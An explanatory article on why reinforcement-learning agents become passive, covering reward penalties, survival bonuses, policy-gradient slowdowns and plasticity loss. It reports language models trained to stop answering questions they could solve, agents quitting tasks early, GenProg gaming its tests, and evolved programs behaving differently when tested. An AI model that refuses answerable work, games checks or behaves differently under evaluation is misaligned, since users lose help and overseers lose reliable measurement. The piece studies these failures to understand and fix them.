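# Whether trained agents become passive, and whether further training removes it

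## What counts as passivity in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Researchers have used the method to train agents that play Go or video games or control robots, and for much of the later training of the language models behind chatbots and software-writing agents.

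Passivity here means behaviour in which an agent takes no effective action towards its task although it could. For example, a simulated car may stay parked at the bottom of a valley, a language model may decline questions it can answer, or a game-playing agent may stop improving even though it keeps playing for weeks. The term doesn't imply laziness, giving up, or any other feeling or motive. According to the selection argument, training pressure eliminates dispositions that make an agent worse at its goal, so more training should remove passivity. Whether this holds depends a good deal on the kind of passivity and what produced it.

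### Agents, rewards and returns

In *Lunar Lander*, a small simulation from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the agent controls a spacecraft that starts at the top of the screen and has to come down on a landing pad. At each step the agent receives the state, which is eight numbers giving the spacecraft's position, velocity, angle, rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then takes one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.

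The simulation gives the agent a reward after every step. Moving towards the pad, slowing down and staying level all raise it, and each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100. The return is the total reward over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), and a return of 200 counts as a solution. Firing the main engine for a hundred frames therefore loses 30 points, much less than the 200 points gained by turning a crash into a safe landing.

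Many training set-ups also discount rewards that arrive later. The return from step $t$ is then

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a landing bonus of 100 points that lies 300 steps ahead counts for about 5 points now, while the fuel for the current frame counts in full. Discounting can make effort look like a bad bargain when the payoff is far enough away.

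### How training changes the policy

In the classical case training starts from a network with random weights, and the craft tumbles. A policy gradient method lets this policy play some episodes and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ for each action $a_t$ that the agent took in state $s_t$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled action more probable. $A_t$ measures how well things went afterwards. The update makes the action more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

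Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the rule by differentiating the expected return. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on $\theta$. So the agent can learn to land without any model of the physics, but it does need samples. An action that the agent never tries contributes no term of its own to the update, however high its return would have been.

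The advantage $A_t$ is how much better an outcome was than a baseline. In its exact form it is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V$ is the expected return from that state, averaged over the policy's actions. Subtracting $V$ makes the updates much less noisy without changing their expected value. It also makes learning relative to the policy's usual results, so a landing worth 150 points becomes less likely if the policy usually gets 180 from the same position. If every attempt earns the same return, the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change, even if that return is poor.

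Two refinements of this rule come up constantly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience and limits how far the policy moves in each round: once an action has become more likely than before by a set margin, typically a fifth or so, further increases bring no gain. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, ranks PPO as the most widely used algorithm among those that learn from the current policy's own fresh experience. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant for language models. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

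$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with near-identical scores therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, no matter how many of its answers were wrong.

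Unlike the lander's policy, a language model's policy starts out writing fluently, because it has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text. The state is a prompt, the action is usually a whole answer, and the reward normally arrives once, at the end, without discounting. To keep the model close to this useful starting point, trainers often add a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the trained policy departs from its starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies spread their probability. A weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Lambert reports that many codebases for training reasoning models now switch the anchor off.

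Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to see how much reward they lead to. In policy-gradient training, most exploration comes from the policy's own randomness, so a policy that assigns nearly all its probability to one action has mostly stopped exploring. To delay this, practitioners often add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness.

### No built-in reason to rest

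Very little in the set-up above supports treating rest as the agent's default, though people tend to interpret an idle agent as they would an idle person or animal, for which effort is tiring and action needs a motive. *Do nothing* is action number 0 of the lander's four, and it is one of the network's outputs just as *fire left engine* is. The network performs the same computation whichever action it outputs, nothing recovers while the engines are off, and the fuel is infinite. A policy that picks among the four actions at random idles a quarter of the time. A random policy also idles a quarter of the time in the version of the simulation with continuous throttles, where "off" covers half the range of each control.

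The forum post *Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL* makes this argument from the opposite behaviour, the twitching seen in many trained agents. An early agent that learned the Atari game Breakout kept jerking its paddle back and forth while the ball was nowhere near. This looks stupid to human viewers, and the post attributes that impression to evolution, since every animal has had to conserve energy and useless movement is a sign of illness or injury. A person who puts down the controller rests their hands and can use the pause to think ahead. The typical game-playing agent gets neither benefit, because it does a fixed amount of computation at every step, about much the same things. If such agents were naturally idle, the Breakout agent should have kept its paddle still while the ball was far away.

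Commenters on the post reasonably objected that when an agent switches rapidly between actions while the scene barely changes, its estimates of what those actions are worth may be unstable, which would make jitter a symptom of poor learning after all. One of them added that stronger agents generally move more like people do. The post argues from examples, and its author knew of no systematic study. But even if the objection is right, it gives no reason to think that an agent with better estimates would prefer rest for its own sake. In a quiet moment, such an agent would be indifferent between actions and might do anything.

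The analogy with tired humans does come back in two situations, and both matter for later cases. One is when the designer puts a price on effort. Roboticists commonly add tiny penalties for movement, to get smooth motion and spare the hardware, and the lander pays for every burst of its engines. Language models meet the same thing in the form of length penalties. The training recipe in *AutoRule* (2025) subtracts

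$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{response length}}{300}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

from the reward. A response at the target length of 300 loses nothing, one twice as long loses half a point, and an empty one would gain half a point. Such a penalty is usually there for good reasons, but it does make saying less worth something in itself. Without it, a language model that stops early has run its network fewer times, and that saving appears nowhere in its reward.

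The other situation is imitation. A language model's starting policy comes from text written by people, who get tired, lose interest, and declare things good enough. A model that predicts such text well can reproduce this behaviour even though it has nothing to conserve, and a KL anchor would then help preserve it. This route to passivity is plausible for language models but has no counterpart in the lander. How often language-model agents become passive this way has to be measured.

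### Four conditions that look alike

An observer who says that an agent "has given up" may mean that it does nothing, that it abandons tasks midway, that it acts but no longer improves, or that its network can no longer learn. The lander could show any of these. It might never fire an engine. It might brake well for half the descent and then cut its engines. It might land every time but waste fuel, so that its return stays at 180. Or it might land perfectly until someone changes the gravity setting, and then fail to adapt because its weights have degraded, although a fresh network could learn the new setting.

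The simplest form of passivity is doing nothing, and the standard example is the continuous version of the MountainCar problem, in which a car starts in a valley. The agent loses a little reward each time it pushes the accelerator and gains 100 points for reaching the hilltop. *PC-PG* (2020) ran PPO on this problem, and the agent quickly learned to do nothing and kept doing nothing for the rest of training. The exploration method introduced in the same paper found a good policy in all five of its runs, so the task was not too hard.

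An agent can also become passive while its score rises. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained language models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Within ten update steps, the models had stopped answering questions that they could demonstrably still solve. Their average reward rose from below zero towards zero, because declining avoided the penalty for wrong answers.

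Abandoning a task midway is different because the agent has been acting, perhaps competently. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined records of reasoning models working as agents and found a pattern it calls premature disengagement, in which the model ends the task based on its own prediction of the outcome, without waiting for feedback from the environment. This can happen when no training is under way, so it requires neither a stalled learning curve nor a damaged network. The same analysis found agents that planned at length but made almost no progress in the environment. The definition of passivity specifies *effective* action because such agents still produce plenty of text. Activity alone can mislead in both directions, as the twitching paddle also shows.

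An agent that acts but no longer improves is on a plateau, meaning its return has stopped improving while still below what is achievable. Plateaus have several causes, which the return curve alone cannot distinguish. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to move 512 differently shaped simulated robots. Some runs stalled even though the network was still changing a great deal in every round. When they tied a stalled agent's updates more closely to earlier versions of its policy, it resumed learning at once and eventually matched agents that had trained that way from the beginning, which shows that its network could still learn.

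The remaining condition, loss of plasticity, is a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define it by training the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same new data, then subtracting the fresh network's final error from the old one's. A positive difference means the old network has lost plasticity. This is different from forgetting, because a network can remember everything it learned and still be unable to learn more.

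A network can become slower to learn new tasks even when no agent is acting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) recorded a series of policies from an agent learning an Atari game, then trained a separate network to predict how well each policy would score, one after another. The network took longer and longer to fit each new task, even though the tasks were closely related and practice should have helped. A network that started afresh each time did not slow down.

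The same paper has the clearest demonstration that these conditions can occur separately in working agents. It describes an experiment on 57 Atari games in which part of each agent's network was given fresh trainable weights partway through training, without initially changing the agent's behaviour. Any later improvement should then come from restored ability to learn. In Phoenix, the agent had stopped improving, and the new weights doubled its final score. In Assault, the agent had reached a similar plateau, but the new weights made no difference. The obstacle in Assault was exploration, because at a score of around 2,800 the game enters a new phase that calls for an action the agent had not needed before. The paper describes lost plasticity as the best interpretation of the Phoenix result, since nobody can measure plasticity directly. With three runs per game, the individual cases remain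 open to doubt. Still, two similar plateaus responded differently to the same treatment, which is hard to explain if "giving up" is a single condition.

One of these conditions can still lead to another. Klein and colleagues list plateaus and insufficient exploration among the effects of lost plasticity, and an agent that does nothing collects experience from which any network would learn little. But a remedy for one condition may have no effect on another, as happened in Assault.

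### Three questions to ask of any case

An agent shows rewarded inaction when acting would earn no more return under the reward as written, whatever its designer intended. Better training will only make such an agent more consistently inactive. If acting would earn more, the inaction is suboptimal, and something in the training is sustaining it.

In the cases that follow, acting counts as worthwhile if the best behaviour the agent could learn would beat staying put, even if its current attempts lose points. Suppose that an attempt to drive up the hill in MountainCar loses $c$ points for effort and succeeds with probability $p$. Success earns 100 points, so trying beats staying put when $100p > c$. Trying is clearly worthwhile for a skilled driver, whose $p$ is close to 1, but a beginner who moves at random has $p$ close to 0 and just loses points. The policy gradient is estimated only from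 the agent's current attempts, so it can push a beginner towards idleness even though a competent version of the same agent would score nearly 100.

If training no longer samples the better behaviour, the size of its reward is irrelevant. A policy that acts usefully once in 10,000 episodes has less than a one-in-ten chance of doing so in a batch of 1,000. Under GRPO with groups of eight, roughly one group in 1,250 will include a useful episode, and if idle attempts all earn the same reward, the other groups provide no learning signal. By contrast, the stalled robots of Beukman and colleagues had training data good enough to learn from, as their immediate recovery showed. The problem was how the updates used that data.

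The test is whether the behaviour returns when the same training continues for longer, with the same reward, algorithm and settings. People often report that further training fixed a passive agent when a change in the training fixed it. The stalled robots recovered under a different setting, and when the researchers switched a healthy agent to the bad setting, its performance fell to the level of the old plateau. The agent in Phoenix needed new weights. Che and colleagues show mathematically that the refusal they studied is not permanent, but that under their assumptions recovery can take exponentially long, so an engineer with a limited training budget would be right to record that further training did not restore the behaviour.

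## Inaction that the reward pays for

Inaction is rewarded when acting would earn no more than doing nothing. Designers rarely intend this. It usually comes from a small term they added to the reward for another purpose, such as smoother movement or fewer falls.

### Charges for acting

If an action carries a penalty $c$ and can add at most $g$ to the return, an agent that maximises its return won't take the action when $c > g$. The parked car in continuous MountainCar isn't an example, since driving well would earn a higher return than staying parked, but the balance between penalty and reward depends on weights that someone chooses by hand. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, recommends setting the penalty for motor effort to zero at first when loading a new robot into its simulations, then increasing it as needed.

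*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the variants that pass the most tests. In one project, the researchers capped the processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. In another, it changed a faulty sorting program to always return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.

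Language-model agents can also become inactive, which Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In one version, the model lost points for each step that produced an error and gained nothing for finishing a proof. Success fell to about zero in all three runs. The highest possible return under that reward is zero, which a model always gets if it attempts nothing.

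Penalties don't have to make an agent passive. In a separate experiment, Li and Shi kept the reward for completing the task and added a penalty for destructive commands, such as dropping a database. The resulting agent committed 0.7 violations per episode, compared with 3.7 for an agent trained on the task reward alone, and issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of about 4. Both agents solved only around a tenth of the tasks, so it's unclear whether a more capable agent would benefit as much.

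The choice of what to penalise also matters. When an airline customer-service agent was penalised for breaking generic rules such as "confirm before calling", it stopped making the risky calls, and its training collapsed within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own procedure, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this, because the agent has to do the lookup anyway to succeed. Li and Shi advise against ever penalising a lack of progress, since an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

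### Paying by the step

Suppose a designer adds a constant $k$ to the reward at every step. Without discounting, the return of an episode that lasts $T$ steps changes from $G$ to

$$G' = G + kT$$

If every episode has the same length, the constant $k$ adds the same amount to every policy's return, so their ranking doesn't change. If the agent's actions affect $T$, a positive $k$ favours long episodes and a negative $k$ favours short ones, which can change whether the agent tries to prolong the episode.

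*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version for an idealised agent that knows its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected return. Death counts as a reward of zero from then on. If all the agent's rewards are negative, every action that keeps it alive is worth less than zero, so it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids certain death. Subtracting a large enough number from every reward therefore makes an agent that avoids death choose it instead, even though the world is otherwise unchanged.

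The cases in between are easier to see on a small grid. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of lecture notes, considers a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns, with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. The best policy depends on the reward for each step that doesn't reach an exit:

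| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.63 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.43 to −0.085 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept some risk of slipping into the other |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round where that is safer |
| −0.022 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means pushing against a wall |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

With a step reward just below zero, a robot next to the −1 exit does best by driving into the wall on its other side, because it can then slip only up or down, never into the exit. It slips with probability 0.2 per step, so getting away takes five attempts on average. An observer would probably think the robot was stuck, although it is on its way to the +1 exit. A robot with a positive step reward may keep moving indefinitely but will never reach that exit.

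Sometimes the sign of the step reward is an unintended result of how the software was written. Some imitation learning algorithms infer a reward from demonstrations, and many implementations wrongly fix the value of the final state at zero. If the inferred rewards elsewhere are negative, the agent learns to end episodes early, and if they are positive, it learns to prolong them. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks, tests for this bias with a three-state problem. The agent can alternate between two of the states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other, so a biased algorithm does well on one and badly on the other. On an ordinary benchmark, the bias might happen to suit the task and make the algorithm look better than it is.

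People who train robots deliberately add a positive constant to the reward. Penalties for effort and jerky motion can make the total reward negative, and then the best policy may be to fall over at once and end the episode. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method that uses human motion to teach robots to move, still includes a fixed survival reward at each step to discourage early termination and keep the total positive.

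### A simulated robot that can earn 5,000 points by standing

The documentation of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged robot, gives enough numbers to work out when such a bonus makes standing still the best policy. The stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Leaving aside a usually small penalty for hard contacts, the reward at each step is

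$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{17} a_i^2$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a_i$ is the torque at each of 17 joints, limited to 0.4 in either direction. The 5 is the survival bonus. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls, which ends it.

A robot that stands still for the whole episode earns about 5,000 points. Walking at 1 metre per second adds 1.25 points per step, or 1,250 over the episode. The effort penalty can't exceed $0.1 \times 17 \times 0.4^2 = 0.272$ points per step, which is the penalty with every joint at full torque. Even then, walking faster than about 0.22 metres per second earns more than standing still. A designer would have to raise the effort weight from 0.1 to about 0.46 before a full-torque walk at 1 metre per second earned no more than standing still.

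This assumes that the robot doesn't fall. A fall forfeits 5 points for every remaining step. Ignoring the effort penalty, a robot walking at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 points per step and needs 800 steps to match the 5,000 points for standing. If it is equally likely to fall at any step, walking earns more than standing only when the chance of falling during a full episode is below about 37%. If the bonus for staying upright were 50 points per step instead of 5, the limit would be about 5%. On ground so rough that no gait could be that reliable, standing would be the best policy, and further training would make the robot stand still more reliably.

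Discounting makes walking more attractive here, although it usually discourages effort. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing is worth about 500 points from the start, and the walker matches that after 160 steps. Falling later than that barely lowers its discounted return, because the discount has already shrunk the bonuses it would lose.

On the default settings, then, a competent walker should beat a standing robot, and an early experiment confirmed this. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) trained an older version of the humanoid, with the same bonus of 5, by trying random changes to a simple policy and moving towards those that scored well. The bonus led this method to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. When the researchers removed the bonus during training but kept it for the final scoring, their policies scored over 6,000 points,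 which showed that standing still was not the best policy. The paper also criticises earlier studies for counting 2,500 points as success, because a robot can earn that by standing for half an episode.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the bonus on a simpler two-legged walker, with ten training runs per setting. With no bonus, finding a basic gait was too hard and the walker fell forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. The default of 1 worked best. They describe both failures as local minima, meaning policies that small changes don't improve, although a quite different policy would do better. The bonus can therefore keep a robot standing still either by making standing the best policy or by making the robot lose too much reward while exploring toward a better one.

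### Pausing Tetris

Playfun, a program from 2013, became well known for pausing Tetris just before it lost. It was a search program, with no policy network to train. It first used a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game to identify which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up. Then it tried many sequences of button presses and chose those that increased the same numbers.

This worked quite well on Super Mario Bros. and terribly on Tetris, where the program stacked pieces worse than random play would and never completed a line. Placing a piece earned a few points immediately, which probably encouraged the program to drop pieces as fast as possible. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program pressed pause and left the game paused. It could press pause because the human player had used that button to get through the menus.

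The program also paused Bubble Bobble when its character was in danger, but it waited only about a thousand frames, until its random search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Some memory values, such as the position in the background music, kept rising during a pause, so a paused game still looked like modest progress. While tuning the program, its developer found that it chose "press no buttons" over every other plan for the same reason, and had to cap how often it could do so.

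In Tetris, pausing was probably the best move left under the program's objective, but only because the program had played so badly until then. A competent player would have kept scoring. Whether inaction is the best policy can therefore depend on the situation from which the policy is judged.

### Organisms that played dead

In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs that evolve in a simulated world. Programs that performed certain tasks got to run faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to see how the programs cope with high mutation rates, without improvements in replication speed interfering. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

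Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. He changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment. That helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that made them run faster only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still run faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

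Ofria's rule rewarded inaction in the test and speed everywhere else. Mutants that were always fast failed the test, and those that were always slow passed it but grew more slowly than their competitors. Although Ofria was selecting against speed, the organisms that did best were slow only on the test inputs.

The same can happen with passivity, because training that penalises idleness in the situations it samples does not directly discourage idleness elsewhere. The anecdote shows that selecting against a trait doesn't always remove it, but digital evolution differs from gradient training, so we can't infer from it how often neural networks acquire such conditional behaviour.

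### Rewards that agents generate for themselves

A passive agent can also get high reward when the reward comes from its own predictions. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of $o$ under the organism's model. Critics object that such an organism would find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in it.

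Defenders reply that surprise is relative to what a creature of that kind expects. If an animal's model gives probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, hunger has a surprise of 2.3 and being fed only 0.1. A dark room without food soon becomes very surprising, so the animal should leave. This answers the objection as long as those expectations stay fixed, but fixed expectations act much like a reward for eating. If the model instead adapts to whatever the animal experiences, it will learn to predict hunger in the dark, and the room becomes attractive again.

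Curious agents have the opposite problem. Designers often encourage exploration by rewarding the agent for its prediction errors, so that it seeks out what it can't yet predict. An agent whose maze contains a television showing random static may stop in front of the screen for good. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 at every step, whereas the error in an ordinary corridor shrinks towards zero as the agent learns what the corridor looks like. When prediction error is the only reward, watching static can therefore be the best policy. If the agent also has a task, it does better watching static than doing the task whenever the static gives more reward per step.

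The remedies change what counts as interesting. One is to reward the decrease in prediction error, which is zero for static because practice doesn't improve the predictions, though small decreases are hard to measure reliably. Another is to train several predictors and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. On static, they all eventually predict 0.5, so the differences disappear. A third is to have the agent predict only the things its actions influence. This excludes a television it only watches, but if the agent has a remote control, its actions do affect the picture and it can get stuck watching again.

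### Comparing inaction with the best active policy

To tell whether a case belongs in this class, we have to compare estimates of the return from the best active policy and the return from doing nothing. Both estimates must use the exact reward from training, including every penalty, bonus and discount. Reda and colleagues scored all their walkers without the survival bonus. That is a fair way to see which one walks best, but we can't tell from those scores whether standing was the best policy under a bonus of 5.

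On a small grid, one can compute exactly whether inaction is optimal. In larger problems, an upper bound on the return sometimes settles the question. Li and Shi's error penalty could never total more than zero, and doing nothing earned zero, so no active policy could have done better. A single active policy with a higher return is enough to show that inaction was suboptimal. That policy can be written by hand, taken from a demonstration, or trained under a different reward and scored under the original one, as in the random-search experiment with the humanoid.

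This comparison can show that a popular reading of a case is wrong. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a simulated wolf that went viral in China. The wolf received 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second. After 20,000 training iterations it had learned to end its life by running into the rock, and many Chinese internet users recognised their own burnout in it. But hitting the rock at once loses 1 point, while a 20-second chase loses 2 and may gain 10, so the chase is better if it succeeds more than one time in ten. According to one of the game's designers, the wolf learned to catch sheep with more training.

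A failed search for a better active policy is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may get stuck on the same passive policy as the original training. The search is worth repeating from different starting points, and with the suspect penalty or bonus removed during training. If no policy it finds beats doing nothing under the original reward, the designer should change the reward before training further.

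## How an agent stays inactive although acting would pay more

If a search finds an active policy that earns more reward than doing nothing, the agent's inactivity must come from how it learns, not from the reward. Training can favour action at every update and still leave the agent idle for longer than anyone is willing to train it. This can happen even in a problem with one decision and two actions.

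### Two actions

Suppose that acting earns 1 and passing earns 0, and that the policy acts with probability $p$. Training adjusts the log-odds of acting, $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The expected reward is simply $p$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)$$

The factor $1-p$ is the advantage of acting, since acting earns 1 and the policy earns $p$ on average. The factor $p$ comes from the policy gradient, which weights each action by how often the policy takes it. The product is positive whenever $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so the exact gradient always makes acting more likely. But if the agent acts only once in 10,000 episodes, the gradient is only about 0.0001.

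If $x$ moves at the rate of this gradient, the time it takes to climb from $p_0$ to even odds is

$$t = \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For small $p_0$ the first term dominates, so the time is about $1/p_0$. One unit of time is one update with a learning rate of 1, so a learning rate of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many updates.

| Starting probability of acting | Time to even odds | Chance that a batch of 64 episodes contains an active one |
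|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 108 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the waiting happens while $p$ is very small. An agent that starts at $p = 0.0001$ spends about 9,000 of its 10,017 units of time getting to 0.001, and its average reward rises by less than a thousandth in that time. The return curve would look flat, and someone watching it might reasonably stop the run. The wait is inversely proportional to the reward for acting, so it takes ten times the reward to make up for a tenfold lower $p$.

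Sampling makes this worse because only batches with an active episode provide any signal, and the last column of the table shows how few there are. The updates are still right on average, but between these batches, other changes to the weights can lower $p$ further, such as those caused by noise from a badly estimated baseline or by learning about other situations that use the same weights. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, makes the update from a single success among 64 attempts about eight times as strong, but it doesn't help when a batch has no successes.

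So the agent has two problems, small updates and missing samples, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, the natural policy gradient rescales each update by how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the weights. Here it divides the update by $p(1-p)$, so the log-odds rise at a constant rate and the climb from 0.0001 takes 9.2 units instead of 10,017. But this calculation uses the exact gradient, and an agent that learns from samples still has to try acting before it has an update to rescale.

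### What the theory guarantees

With more than two actions, a policy network usually produces one number $\theta_a$ per action, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. For a single decision, each $\theta_a$ changes in proportion to $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. As with two actions, the factor $\pi(a)$ slows learning about actions the policy rarely takes.

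Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this method still finds the best action eventually. After $t$ updates, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2 t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If all $K$ actions start out equally likely, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound is quite reassuring. If $c$ is 0.0001, the bound doesn't drop below 0.1 until a billion updates have passed, though an actual run may be much faster. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate number for each action in each state. For problems with many states it also assumes that training can start in any of them. If training never reaches a state, the gradient there is zero, and the policy in that state never improves.

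A second paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, confirms that the slowness is real and doesn't just reflect a loose bound. From some starting policies, training needs at least a time proportional to $1/(\Delta \cdot \pi(a^*))$ to get away from a poor action, where $\pi(a^*)$ is the initial probability of the best action and $\Delta$ is its lead over the second best. This is the $1/p$ law of the two-action problem, and it holds for every learning rate up to 1. Mei and colleagues also tried larger learning rates and normalised gradients, which worked poorly even on simple problems.

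With two actions, the probability of acting never falls, but with three it can. In one experiment, Mei and colleagues used three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which can stand for acting well, passing and acting badly. The policy started with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, like an untrained agent that mostly acts badly. Its average reward was about 0.15, so acting well and passing were both much better than average. But the agent passed five times as often as it acted well, so training pushed it towards passing more than four times as strongly. The policy first moved towards passing, and the probability of acting well fell. It took more than 7,000 updates to escape. When the two small probabilities were swapped, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

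The bad action keeps doing damage even after it has become rare. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain that an occasional bad attempt pulls the average reward below the reward for passing. Passing then has a positive advantage, and because the policy passes nearly all the time, that small advantage gets almost full weight. Near the point where the agent always passes, acting well gains on passing only if

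$$\frac{\pi(\text{act well})}{\pi(\text{act badly})} \geq \frac{r(\text{pass}) - r(\text{act badly})}{2\,\big(r(\text{act well}) - r(\text{pass})\big)}$$

In the experiment above, an agent has to be four times as likely to act well as to act badly before acting earns as much as passing. If good attempts earn 1, bad ones lose 1 and passing earns 0, attempts have to succeed at least half the time. Agents early in training often succeed less than that. For a language model, declining to answer can be a form of passing.

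Problems with many states can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Training used exact gradients, started with all actions equally likely, and could begin in any state. The number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average return was still at least

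$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The time multiplies along the chain, because each main state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. Leaving constants aside, if the first states took 1,000 updates, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. This is a worst case that the researchers designed, and ordinary tasks needn't resemble it. It does rule out any general promise that enough further training will be an affordable amount.

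### Speeding up the escape

Entropy bonuses are the usual remedy. Mei and colleagues proved that with a bonus of weight $\tau$, the shortfall shrinks exponentially instead of like $1/t$, although the final policy remains slightly random. The exponential rate again depends on the smallest action probability. In the two-action problem the gradient becomes $p(1-p)(1-\tau x)$. At $p = 0.0001$, a bonus with $\tau = 0.1$ almost doubles the gradient, which is too small an increase to do much for an agent that is already idle.

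The bonus is better at keeping the agent from becoming passive. Suppose the agent's early attempts lose 1 point on average, so training pushes it towards passing. The probability of acting settles at about 0.00005 with $\tau = 0.1$ and about 0.007 with $\tau = 0.2$, nearly 150 times as high. The stronger bonus still allows the agent to act more than 99% of the time once its attempts have improved enough to earn 1 point.

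A log barrier, which penalises very small probabilities much more heavily, does help an idle agent. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports that with a suitable weight, the number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the two-action problem, adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\ln p + \ln(1-p)\right)$ to the objective adds $\lambda(\frac{1}{2} - p)$ to the gradient, which doesn't vanish as $p$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $p = 0.0001$, the barrier's term in the gradient is about 50 times as large as the reward's.

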